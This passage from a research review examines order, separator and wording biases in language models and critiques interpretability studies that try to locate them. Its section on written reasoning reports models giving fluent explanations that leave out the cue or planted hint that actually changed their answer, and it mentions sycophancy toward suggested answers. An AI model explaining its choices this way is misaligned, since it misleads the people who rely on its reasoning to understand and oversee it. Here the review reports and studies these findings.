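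Wu and colleagues proved that the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows without limit. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, as do the products of the value matrices across layers. Under these assumptions, no permitted attention weight can shrink toward zero, so every layer shifts more influence to the first token.

This first result leaves out positional encodings, many of which favour nearby text. With an encoding that reduces attention exponentially with distance, at a rate m, the greatest influence after t layers comes from about

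$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. For m = 0.5, that is 49 tokens back after 32 layers and 99 after 64. A stronger decay moves the peak toward recent text, while more layers move it toward the beginning.

In small trained networks, extra layers increased the bias toward early items even when the training data had none. Training on data that favoured the first and last positions produced a bias toward both ends. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes the work as discovering the "root cause", but also quotes Wu on the role of training data.

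Real models have a residual stream, which changes the prediction considerably. If each layer in the three-token example keeps half of the old state, the tokens' shares of influence after three layers are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, so the middle token has the least. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) developed this version of the theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. In their model, masking favours early text, while the residual stream and positional encodings favour recent text. Influence collapses onto the first token only if the total contribution of attention grows without limit as layers are added. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without a residual stream.

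If "Report it" has more influence on the final state because it comes first, the model may favour or reject it more strongly. The theory therefore explains why place can matter but not why Sonnet avoids the first option. Lin and colleagues also found that attention did not match choices. Llama-3.1-8B attended fairly evenly to options throughout the list and Phi-4-mini attended more to later ones, yet both chose early options too often. Attention weights alone therefore can't predict the choice, but this doesn't refute the theory, which concerns influence accumulated over all layers.

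### Order effects inside language models

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models several conflicting pieces of evidence. On one summarization task with about three pieces per prompt, the first piece accounted for 69% of the measured contribution to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries. The first position kept an advantage when the pieces were randomly reordered.

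Yang and colleagues then recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Let c be the state when the prompt contains all the evidence, $a_i$ the state when it contains only piece i, and μ the average of the single-piece states. They measured how far the combined state leaned toward each piece with

$$b_i = \frac{(c - \mu) \cdot (a_i - \mu)}{\lVert c - \mu \rVert \, \lVert a_i - \mu \rVert}$$

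The combined state was biased toward the first piece at every layer. Yang and colleagues call this a representation-level effect, as opposed to a bias that arises only when the model produces its output.

The measurement covers every layer but only the last token position. The last token can attend to all the evidence from the first layer onward, so it could give too much weight to the first piece even if the model had processed every piece equally well. A bias toward the first piece at every layer therefore doesn't show that the bias arises while the model processes the evidence.

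The comparison could also exaggerate the lean. If the evidence comes in the same part of every prompt, the full prompt and the prompt with only the first piece are identical up to the end of that piece, so the states over it are identical too. Every later piece has a different position and different text before it in the full prompt than in its single-piece prompt. The combined state could therefore resemble the first single-piece state without any preference for the first piece. Replacing the missing pieces with neutral text of the same length would control for this.

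Yang and colleagues also steered the model toward μ as it wrote, and they treat the resulting gains as causal support for their explanation. The unevenness of the model's summaries on the same task, where 0 means equal use of all pieces, fell from 41.5 to 30.8. A comparison vector that increases reliance on the context in general reduced it only to 35.7. On questions about dated evidence, steering toward μ raised accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7%, but the comparison vector raised it to 34.7%, so most of that gain may have little to do with order. The change in the summaries is therefore better evidence for the explanation.

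Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, asked three sizes of Qwen2.5 which of two companies was the better investment. The models replied with a stock ticker, so option letters could not affect their choices. In the 7-billion-parameter model, listing a company first typically raised its probability by 23 to 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the typical change was close to zero for most criteria but 28 points for risk.

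Dimino and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token and found little difference between the two tickers' scores in early layers. The difference grew sharply after about layer 20 in the smaller models and around layers 35 to 40 in the largest. They conclude that position bias arises mainly in the middle and late layers. But, as with option letters, the lens could miss a preference that the model doesn't yet represent as a ticker. Their results are compatible with those of the other study, which compared whole states rather than the scores of two tokens.

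Dimino and colleagues also projected the states at other token positions and found the largest differences in the second half of the prompt. They then switched off individual attention heads and measured how much one ticker's lead over the other changed. This tests each head's causal effect, but switching off a head that helps the model recognise the better company would also produce a large change. To isolate the effect of place, they would have to compare each head's effect across both orders of the same pair. Neither study changes the states at the option or evidence tokens, so neither can show whether order alters an evaluation stored there.

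### When reversing two options reverses a preference

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found an extreme order effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also stated a time horizon, which is when the outcome would count. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders.

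| Stated horizon | Same choice in both orders | Chose the ten-year option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 96% |
| 1 month | 31% | 34% |
| 3 months | 83% | 8% |
| 6 months | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 47% |
| 2 years | 0% | 50% |
| 5 years | 6% | 53% |
| 10 years or more | 100% | 100% |

At one to five years, the model almost always chose whichever option came first, which makes the overall shares look like indifference. Reversing the order changed the share of ten-year choices by up to 100 percentage points in this range, but had no effect at six months or at ten years or more. Replacing the labels a and b with x and y made little difference, though both pairs are in alphabetical order.

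The questions with horizons of one to five years have a clear answer, because only the six-month option pays out in time. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in both orders in at least 94% of these cases, so Qwen's instability reflects its own poor handling of the deadline. At one month, neither option pays out in time, and the order affects the answers again.

Other models had the opposite bias. With no stated horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. The model also favored the last option in Ovcharov's exam, which had completely different content.

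*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models acting as judges also show the strongest position bias when two responses are similar in quality. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four models, which could detect the bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

A late bias of fixed size would explain Qwen's pattern, because it reverses only small leads. If coming first adds 2 logits, an option that leads by 6 on content at ten years wins in both orders, but one that leads by 0.3 at two years loses when it is listed second.

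Order-dependent evaluation would lead to the same choices. The model might evaluate the first option on its own, then rate the second lower because the first is already acceptable. At ten years, the match between the horizon and the payment date could outweigh this order effect. At two years, where the model hardly distinguishes the options, the order effect could determine the choice.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the time preference mainly to layers 17 to 35 of the model and found that the two choices became cleanly separable only at the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. But their patching experiments were designed to locate the time preference, not the effect of option order. The late separation is compatible with either explanation, since the model could be combining evaluations at those tokens that already depend on order.

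Measuring logits at every horizon would be an easy first test. A constant late bonus should produce the same logit gap between the two orders at ten years as at two, even though the order changes the choice only at two. If the gap varied, the bonus could not be constant, but it could still arise late. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that reversed choices also don't show whether a model always prefers one place or reacts to something in a particular comparison.

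A more decisive experiment would block attention from the second option to the first, while keeping every token's position and letting the last token attend to both. The order effect should shrink or disappear if the model's evaluation of the second option depends on the first, but remain if the bias arises only at the last token. Blocking attention can disturb a model in unintended ways, so the researcher would need to block the same amount of attention to irrelevant text as a control.

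If the order effect persisted, it could still come from either the final comparison of the options or the selection of an answer. Asking the model which option it would turn down could help separate these explanations. A model that tends to name the first option would name it under either question, while a model that rates the first option more highly would take the first and turn down the second. The new wording could also affect the evaluation, so the researcher should first check that the two questions get opposite answers at six months and ten years, where Qwen's choice doesn't depend on order.

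## Separators, layout and wording, and why studies place their effects at different depths

When an evaluator puts worked examples before a question, some character has to separate them. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Changing the separator moved accuracy on the MMLU exam by up to 29 points in open-weight models and 46 points in GPT-4o.

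| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of all 30 | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 45.6 |

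The gap between the best and worst of 30 scores depends heavily on outliers. In GPT-4o, the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the line break, the most ordinary choice, is a high outlier at 12 points above the average. The gap also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, it ranged from 1.8 to 10.5 points across the four open models, while on CommonsenseQA it was 29 points in the smaller Llama and 40 in the larger one.

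Su and colleagues cite Sclar and colleagues, who found differences of up to 76 points between prompt formats on an older set of tasks. Neither that figure nor the spreads in the table, whose models date from 2024, can be carried over to current models. The order of the options hardly affected the recent closed models that Ok and colleagues tested, so a 46-point loss from a question mark seems unlikely in them. But a model that is insensitive to option order could still do worse with an odd separator.

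### What the separator disrupts

When a separator such as an ampersand between a prompt's examples lowers accuracy, much of the loss seems to come from the model failing to recognise how the prompt is organised, rather than from missing knowledge. Su and colleagues added one line to the prompt that named the separator, and average accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.2% to 77.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 14.2 points. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on conversations with randomly varied separators didn't help, perhaps because those conversations contained no worked examples.

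This leaves open whether the separator affects how the model evaluates the options or how it selects a letter. A separator between examples, unlike the space before the answer letter, comes before the real question, so every later state can depend on it, including those at the question and the options.

Su and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a task where the model finds a key in a list and returns its value. Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. Using a line break instead of a space raised the right key's "attention score", relative to the other keys, by 25%. They conclude that a good separator steers attention to the relevant text.

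These scores come from feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. They therefore indicate how much the model relies on the right key, but not which layer or attention head is responsible. A model has to rely on that key to answer correctly, so the score would probably rise whatever the separator had disrupted.

### Three studies with three different depths

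Other researchers have tried to find the depth at which formatting or wording takes effect, and their answers range from the first layers to the last.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, studied reward models, which score replies to guide the training of other models. Reward models often give a higher score to a reply with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and bullet points, than to the same reply in plain text. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, they compared 500 replies with and without Markdown to find features that responded consistently to the formatting. Most of the top 100 features were in layers 1 to 3.

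In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied wording that earlier research associates with women or men. They used GPT-4 to rewrite requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words such as "we", and the other was more direct. For emails and job applications, the hedged requests mostly produced plainer and less formal documents. They then patched states from the direct request into the run on the hedged one in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The output changed most when they patched layers 0 to 7 of the model's 28 layers.

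Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, reworded moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas and recorded when a model changed its choice. They applied the logit lens at the token where the model decides. The readings for changed and unchanged choices were almost the same until the last few layers, where they separated sharply. Hwang and colleagues infer that framing does not change the intermediate representations of meaning and acts in the final stages.

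| Study | Cue | Model | Token position | Method | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Markdown in a reply | Reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B | Average over the text | Sparse autoencoder features | Mostly layers 1 to 3; searched 0 to 9 |
| Van Koevering and Field | Gender-associated wording of a request | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Not specified | Activation patching | Strongest in layers 0 to 7 |
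| Hwang and colleagues | Reworded dilemmas | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Decision token | Logit lens | Last few layers |

### Why early and late results can both be right

A cue enters the network at the tokens that differ between two prompts. Suppose two versions of the nurse prompt differ in one character, and a researcher patches the state at that character before the first layer. This makes the patched run identical to the other run, so the patching score is 1. The score would be 1 whether the character changes the model's evaluation of reporting or only its choice of letter. By the higher layers, attention has already copied information about the character to other positions, so patching the same position transfers less of its effect.

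Both hypotheses therefore predict a large effect at the changed tokens in early layers. The logit lens, by contrast, tends to place effects in late layers. A cue could enter in layer 1, change the evaluation of an option in layer 12 and first appear in the lens at layer 28. How much of this explanation applies to the three studies depends on their procedures.

Sun and colleagues did not use patching, but their method also favours finding effects where the formatting enters the network. They selected features that respond to Markdown, and one of the top features, in layer 3, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. A network can detect such a pattern from neighbouring tokens, so it would naturally do so in early layers. Sun and colleagues also could not have found late features, because they searched only up to layer 9. Their autoencoders came from the base model and did not reproduce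 the reward models' states well beyond that layer.

They did test whether the features matter, by switching off the top ten. In their benchmark's hard comparisons, the wrong reply has the better formatting, and in the easy ones, the right reply does. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on the easy ones. When both replies had the same formatting, it fell by only about 1 point. So the early features influence the score, but the average gap between easy and hard comparisons only shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. The remaining 70% of the gap could come from weaker early features, later layers or other differences in style.

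A reward model outputs an evaluation of the reply instead of selecting a letter, so formatting changes the evaluation itself here. This is a clear case of what the evaluation hypothesis describes, but the model only rates text, and formatting could still be adding a fixed bonus to an otherwise unchanged judgment.

Van Koevering and Field's result is harder to interpret because the effect peaks in early layers but is only slightly smaller in later ones. They measured the effect of a patch by KL divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities of two distributions. The divergence averaged 6.4 to 6.6 in the five layers with the largest effects, all among layers 0 to 7, and was still 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22.

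The description of the patching doesn't give the token positions, and the numbers don't match either of the simplest possibilities. If the states at all positions had been replaced, the rest of the run would be identical to the run on the other prompt, and the divergence would be the same at every layer. If only the last state had been replaced, and both prompts ended with the same token, a patch in the first layers should have had little effect. The two requests also usually differ in length, so a patch across many positions could put one word's state in the place of another's.

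The divergence also measures how far the output moved from the unpatched output, not whether it moved toward the output for the direct request. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 6.5 means that tokens likely under one distribution are typically hundreds of times less likely under the other. Two requests for the same email might produce such a difference in the first word of the reply, but so might a patch that disrupted the model's computation. The usual patching score, which measures movement toward the other prompt's output, would help distinguish these cases.

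Van Koevering and Field's probe raises a similar question. It separated the two kinds of request with 96% accuracy after one layer but only 50%, or chance, on the input vectors. They report averaging the states over each prompt. An average of input vectors reflects which words the prompt contains, and the hedged email requests had about nine hedges each, compared with about three in the direct ones, so a classifier should have detected the difference. Chance accuracy would make sense if the probe had received only a final token that both prompts shared.

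### A late reading that leaves room for an earlier effect

The usual limit of the logit lens applies directly to Hwang and colleagues, who read the scores of the two answer letters at one position. Their comparison has a further limitation. For each dilemma, they calculated how much the rewording changed the lead of the originally chosen option over the other:

$$\Delta = (\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{other}})_{\text{reworded}} - (\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{other}})_{\text{before}}$$

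They then subtracted the average Δ for dilemmas where the choice stayed the same from the average for those where it flipped. If rewording shifted the internal evaluation equally in both groups, the subtraction would cancel the shift. Even then, the choice could flip in only one group because its original leads were smaller.

Some separation in the last layer is also almost inevitable, since the final scores determine the answer and the groups are defined by whether the answer changed. How early the separation begins is more informative. With rewordings that emphasise a value such as security, modest differences appeared from the middle layers onward, so even with the lens, not every effect appears only at the end. The sign of Δ is also puzzling, because a flip should make it negative, yet in Llama and Qwen the separation under one kind of rewording went in both directions.

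The same study also contains evidence for an effect earlier in the model. To make choices more stable, Hwang and colleagues recorded how rewording moved the last token's state at 60% to 70% of the model's depth, and removed the four main directions of that movement. They combined this with a steering vector and a prompt about core values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full method reduced the rate of flips caused by changes in time perspective from 30.2% to 13.3%. Using the steering vector and prompt without the removal step raised it to 45.6%.

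The rewording had therefore changed the last token's state well before the final layers, and removing the change affected the answer. Removing directions could also reduce flips by making a model less responsive to the dilemma in general. But the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that framing leaves intermediate representations unchanged.

### How a difference in layout reaches the last token

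*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) provides evidence about the layers in between. Liu and Chu put the same multiple-choice questions into 12 templates with different instructions, line breaks and closing words. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the right letter differed by an average of 2.49 between templates. They then ran one template, replaced a state with its counterpart from another template, and compared the result with the second template's normal output. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 at three quarters.

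Overwriting every position would have reduced the difference to zero at any depth, so they evidently replaced only the last token's state, which is the one used in their mathematics. If so, the last token held about a third of the template's effect after a quarter of the layers and 71% after three quarters. The rest arrived later, as the last token continued to attend to earlier positions. A layout effect can thus begin early and build up over most of the network, which fits neither a purely early nor a purely late account.

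However, the log-probability they measured depends both on how likely the model is to answer with a letter and on which letter it prefers. Some templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others stop after the last option, where a model might begin a sentence instead. Suppose a model gives the four letters 90% of the probability in one template and 9% in another, with the same ratios between them. The log-probability of the right letter drops by 2.3, nearly the whole average difference, although the model prefers the same option just as strongly. The difference in log-probability between letters would be a better measure. The same problem affects their finding that templates explain more of the variation in logits than questions do.

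Liu and Chu also offer a mathematical explanation. For a small difference Δh between two states, the change in log-probability is at most about

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

where g is the gradient, which describes how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in the state. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70 over the layers, and the bound grew with it. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained drew pictures of the same class together. But they scaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits any distance to 2, and evidently did not do so for the language models. Since vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, the distances could grow even if the prompts became more similar in direction.

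### When new wording changes the question

The studies also differ in how much of the content their changes preserve. Changing a separator or a line break leaves every word of a dilemma in place, but rewording can add information, and a model that changes its answer may be responding sensibly to that information.

One of Van Koevering and Field's original requests is for help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. The hedged version is a request for guidance on "how to write an email", while the direct version includes "I need to email my professor". A reader could reasonably answer the first with advice and the second with a draft. Most rewrites were closer to the original, and the majority of human raters judged that 57 of the 60 requests checked kept the same task. Even so, asking to work on something "together" indicates what kind of help the user wants.

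Hwang and colleagues tried to preserve all the facts when they reworded the dilemmas, and a language model checked the results, but two rewrites that received perfect scores changed the facts. One original dilemma describes a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization", and the new version calls the disaster "certain and absolute". In another, an option to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes one to fund its "enduring needs". These are different policies, and someone with stable values could support one and reject the other.

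Ordinary paraphrases show how often choices change without deliberate reframing. Rewording that emphasised a value flipped 36% to 47% of choices, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. On average, more vivid wording flipped no more choices than paraphrases did. The paraphrase results are arguably more troubling for anyone measuring values, because about a fifth of these models' choices seem to have depended on wording that was meant to make no difference.

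The size of a change in a model's internal states doesn't match the size of the change in meaning either. Liu and Chu found that typing errors usually moved a model's states further than stray spaces, punctuation and capitals did, and that replacing one to three words with synonyms moved them least. Typing errors break words into unusual tokens, so they disturb the input most, even though a human reader can still understand it.

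Layout can carry meaning. Bold text can mark what matters, and a separator shows where an example ends. A practical test is whether a change in layout would give a careful reader any reason to answer the dilemma differently. Replacing a line break with a semicolon would not, so any resulting change in the model's choice is a fault in the model or the questionnaire.

### Exchanging the text and the question separately

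Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a sharper design, though to study post-training rather than formatting. Post-training is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models read a German text and then a question asking whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock compared each base model with a version trained further by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Both versions received the same prompt, so their token positions matched one to one, and Laubrock could copy states between them at the text alone or at the question and answer cue that followed it.

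The measure was d′, which describes how well the answers separate human texts from AI texts. It is 0 at chance and negative if the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like. On summaries of textbook chapters, fine-tuning lowered d′ in Apertus 1.5 8B from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the base model's states over the text with the fine-tuned model's left d′ at 0.43. Replacing its states after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. Putting the base model's states after the text into the fine-tuned model raised d′ to 0.41, while putting in its states over the text had almost no effect. OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern.

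At this depth, then, the difference between the versions was in how the later tokens used the text. The score of −0.42 is well below that of either model, which shows that such hybrids can behave differently from both. In OLMo, the states over the text did not transfer the difference at any of the 12 depths Laubrock tested, but in Apertus they transferred between a fifth and two thirds of it at several depths up to layer 12, and none from layer 14 onward.

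Laubrock also built models from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. In Apertus, replacing the first eight of the base model's 32 layers with fine-tuned ones was enough to eliminate its ability to separate the summaries. The decisive weights were therefore in early layers, but by mid-depth the difference they produced was at late token positions. Studies could describe this same effect as early or late, depending on whether they reported only layer depth or only token position.

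As Laubrock points out, a null result for the text at layer 16 doesn't show that the text's states are irrelevant. By then, later positions have already attended to the receiving model's own version of the text in lower layers.

### A formatting experiment built the same way

A researcher could apply this design to layout with one model and two prompts. Both prompts would have two worked examples before the nurse question, separated by line breaks in one and ampersands in the other. The separators have to occupy the same number of tokens, without merging with their neighbours, so that all positions match. Each prompt then has an opening part with the examples and separators, a middle part with the question and options, and a few final tokens such as "Answer: (".

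The researcher would store the states of the first two parts in both versions, at every layer. The model would then recompute the final tokens while reading the opening from one version and the question and options from the other. Exchanging the states at every layer avoids the problem Laubrock describes, because the final tokens have no access to the original states. The table gives invented results for the lead of reporting over talking.

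| Opening from | Question and options from | Lead of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Line-break version | Line-break version | 1.2 |
| Ampersand version | Ampersand version | −0.4 |
| Line-break version | Ampersand version | 1.1 |
| Ampersand version | Line-break version | −0.3 |

The layout changes the lead by 1.6 in total. Exchanging only the question and options changes it by 0.1, and exchanging only the opening by 1.5. Here the separator would hardly affect how the model processes the dilemma and would act almost entirely on the final tokens. If the last two values were swapped, the layout would already have changed the states over the question and options.

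In the patching experiments by Wong and colleagues, the state at the end of an option seemed to carry the option's letter as well as an evaluation. The researcher should therefore repeat the exchange with a different ending, for example one that asks the model to name the better action in words. A changed evaluation should affect that answer too, but a change in how the model links options to letters should not. Averaging over both letter assignments and both orders would remove simpler biases toward a particular letter or position.

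The researcher should also choose the dilemmas without using the measurements that test them. Selecting cases because the ampersand reversed the answer guarantees a large difference, part of which may be an accident of that prompt. The researcher could use one pair of separators to find sensitive dilemmas and another pair to test them. To check the procedure, the researcher can take both parts from the ampersand version. Since both runs use the same model, this must reproduce that version's normal output exactly, and any discrepancy means an error in the code.

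A researcher can test a layout change after the options, such as a dash instead of the colon in "Answer:", without exchanging any states, so the test works even on closed models. As with the space before the answer letter, the states over the question and options are the same in both versions, so a reversed answer must arise in the final tokens. If a dash reverses the choice between reporting and talking, the model either had not finished comparing the two actions by the end of the list or lost the result before producing the letter.

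## Whether surface cues change the written reasoning

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, so we can test where a letter preference acts without access to their internal states. Suppose a model reads the nurse question, writes three paragraphs about patient safety and loyalty to the colleague, and then gives a letter. If a preference for the letter A acts only when the model produces that letter, the paragraphs should favour the same action whichever action is labelled A. If it acts earlier, swapping the letters should change which action the paragraphs favour. A preference that acts only at the end should also affect the answer less after reasoning, because once the model has written "the nurse should report it", it only has to look up the letter for reporting. As this predicts, the accuracy gap between the two ways of tokenizing the answer letter did shrink after reasoning.

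The test can show whether a cue acts before or after the written reasoning, but not whether it affects how the model evaluates the actions or how it selects one. At the last token of the prompt, a model could favor the letter A without rating its action any higher, then write reasoning that defends that action. Reasoning that stays the same when the letters change is therefore good evidence that the cue acts late, but if the reasoning switches sides, the cue may have changed the model's evaluation or only its selection. A late bias can still affect the final answer if the reasoning ends undecided, as it easily might in a dilemma.

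### Worked examples whose answer is always A

The best-known version of this test is in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023), which put worked examples before each question and reordered the examples' options so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning for it that did not mention the pattern. The bias therefore affected the written reasoning as well as the answers, though those models are now long out of date.

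The closest successor found almost no effect. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 100 medical exam questions, after three worked examples whose right answer was always B. When the right answer to the new question was a different letter, the models chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases, and their accuracy was 1 to 10 percentage points higher than without the pattern. When the right answer was B, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 7 points. A pull toward B would have lowered accuracy in the first case and raised it in the second. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but position had hardly any influence on the models' choices.

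Three examples are a weak pattern, and these models answered about nine in ten of the questions correctly without any examples, so they probably gave most of the right options much higher probability than the alternatives. With only 100 questions, the result is also compatible with a true rate of wrong B answers as high as 7%. The experiment is reassuring about exams but provides little evidence about questions where a model gives two or more options similar probability.

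The same models followed an explicit hint much more often. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A hint isn't a surface cue, because it adds content that a reader might have reason to trust. But the result shows that a current model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out what changed its answer.

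Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for such influences inside five families of open-weight models. Their seven cues included suggested answers and a spurious pattern of squares in the worked examples. They took questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, averaged its internal state at the last token when it gave in to the cue, and subtracted the average when it resisted. Subtracting this direction from the model's state as it ran corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the cues had caused, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The signal was clearest in layers 55% to 74% of the way through the models.

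Part of that direction may reflect uncertainty, since a model is more likely to follow the cue when it favors its original answer by only a small margin. Gupta and colleagues also told the models to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. Their result therefore shows that cues of this kind leave a usable trace well before the last layers, but not whether that trace would affect reasoning written before the answer.

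### When reasoning enlarges a position bias

In a study of economic choices, reasoning made position bias worse. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with 12% and 20%. They described the logit lead of option A over option B as

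$$\Delta u = \alpha + \kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R)$$

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR the difference in a measure of risk, and β the model's aversion to risk. The scale κ is the number of logits that one percentage point of return is worth. The constant α is the bonus for the option that comes first and has the letter A. Each pair of portfolios appeared in both orders, so the letter and the place moved together.

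The table shows their estimates with and without step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns show α divided by κ, which is the bonus in percentage points of expected return.

| Model | α, direct | α, reasoning | κ, direct | κ, reasoning | α/κ, direct | α/κ, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
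| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

In Llama, the bonus α grew about fifteenfold, but much of that growth reflects a general increase in how decisive the model's choices were. The bonus roughly tripled when measured by what the model would give up for it. It also grew by this measure in Ministral and Gemma, so greater decisiveness explains only part of the increase.

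The reversed sign of Qwen's α is weaker evidence. When Buchanan and Foster drew the portfolio pairs at random instead of using their designed set, Qwen's α without reasoning averaged −0.99 over ten draws. The direction of its bias therefore depended on the choice of portfolios even without reasoning, and its α after reasoning is close to that average.

Comparing α before and after reasoning is also difficult. Once a model has written "I prefer the first portfolio", the letter A may lead by ten logits because the model is only repeating its conclusion. Suppose that, after reasoning, the model picks the first option in both orders for one pair in ten, and the same portfolio in both orders for the rest. The ten-logit leads cancel in the consistent pairs, so α is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Without reasoning, leads are often small, so an α of 1 could decide a much larger share of choices.

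The share of choices that position determines would be easier to compare. In pooled results from seven models answering without reasoning, that share was 0% when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the two had about the same estimated value. Measuring this share after reasoning would show whether users would notice the larger α.

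Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalize the position bias, but their estimates come from the final choice and don't test this. Testing it would require reading the reasoning for both orders of a pair and recording whether it emphasizes a risky portfolio's return when that portfolio comes first and its risk when it comes second.

### When reasoning evens out the positions

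On exam questions, reasoning usually reduces the effect of answer position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy. When prompts had no worked examples, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced this difference in six of eight models. It fell from 15.3 to 5.1 points in the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, and from 12.1 to 2.7 in Qwen3-235B. It rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points in DeepSeek-V3.2 and stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2.

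With five worked examples, the difference fell in seven models but rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points in GPT-5.2. Even with reasoning, large differences remained in some other languages, including 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic and 20.8 for GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also hid the document that contained the answer among 19 others. The results of two DeepSeek models varied less with the document's position when their thinking mode was on. The researchers examined 65 questions on which thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two thirds of them, the model without thinking had failed to compare conflicting documents or had missed the most relevant one.

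Failing to find a document in the middle of the prompt is a different problem from preferring the first option. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the position of information affects reasoning mostly through retrieval, and that accuracy varies much less with position once a model has found the information. A model that reasons at length has more chances to find a document in the middle of the prompt. Two short options are hard to overlook, so the improvement with documents is weak evidence of how a model chooses between them.

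Qwen3-8B appears in both the exam study and the portfolio study, so the choice of models is less likely to explain the conflict. With reasoning, its accuracy difference on MMLU fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while the size of its α for portfolios grew from 0.3 to 1.1. The studies used different measures, but the difference in tasks may also explain the conflict. Reasoning about an exam question can establish the answer firmly enough that a preference for a position doesn't change the choice. When the choice is between more return and less risk, there are good arguments on both sides, so reasoning can add support for whichever option the model favoured at the start. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has yet tested it by giving one model both kinds of question and scoring them in the same way.

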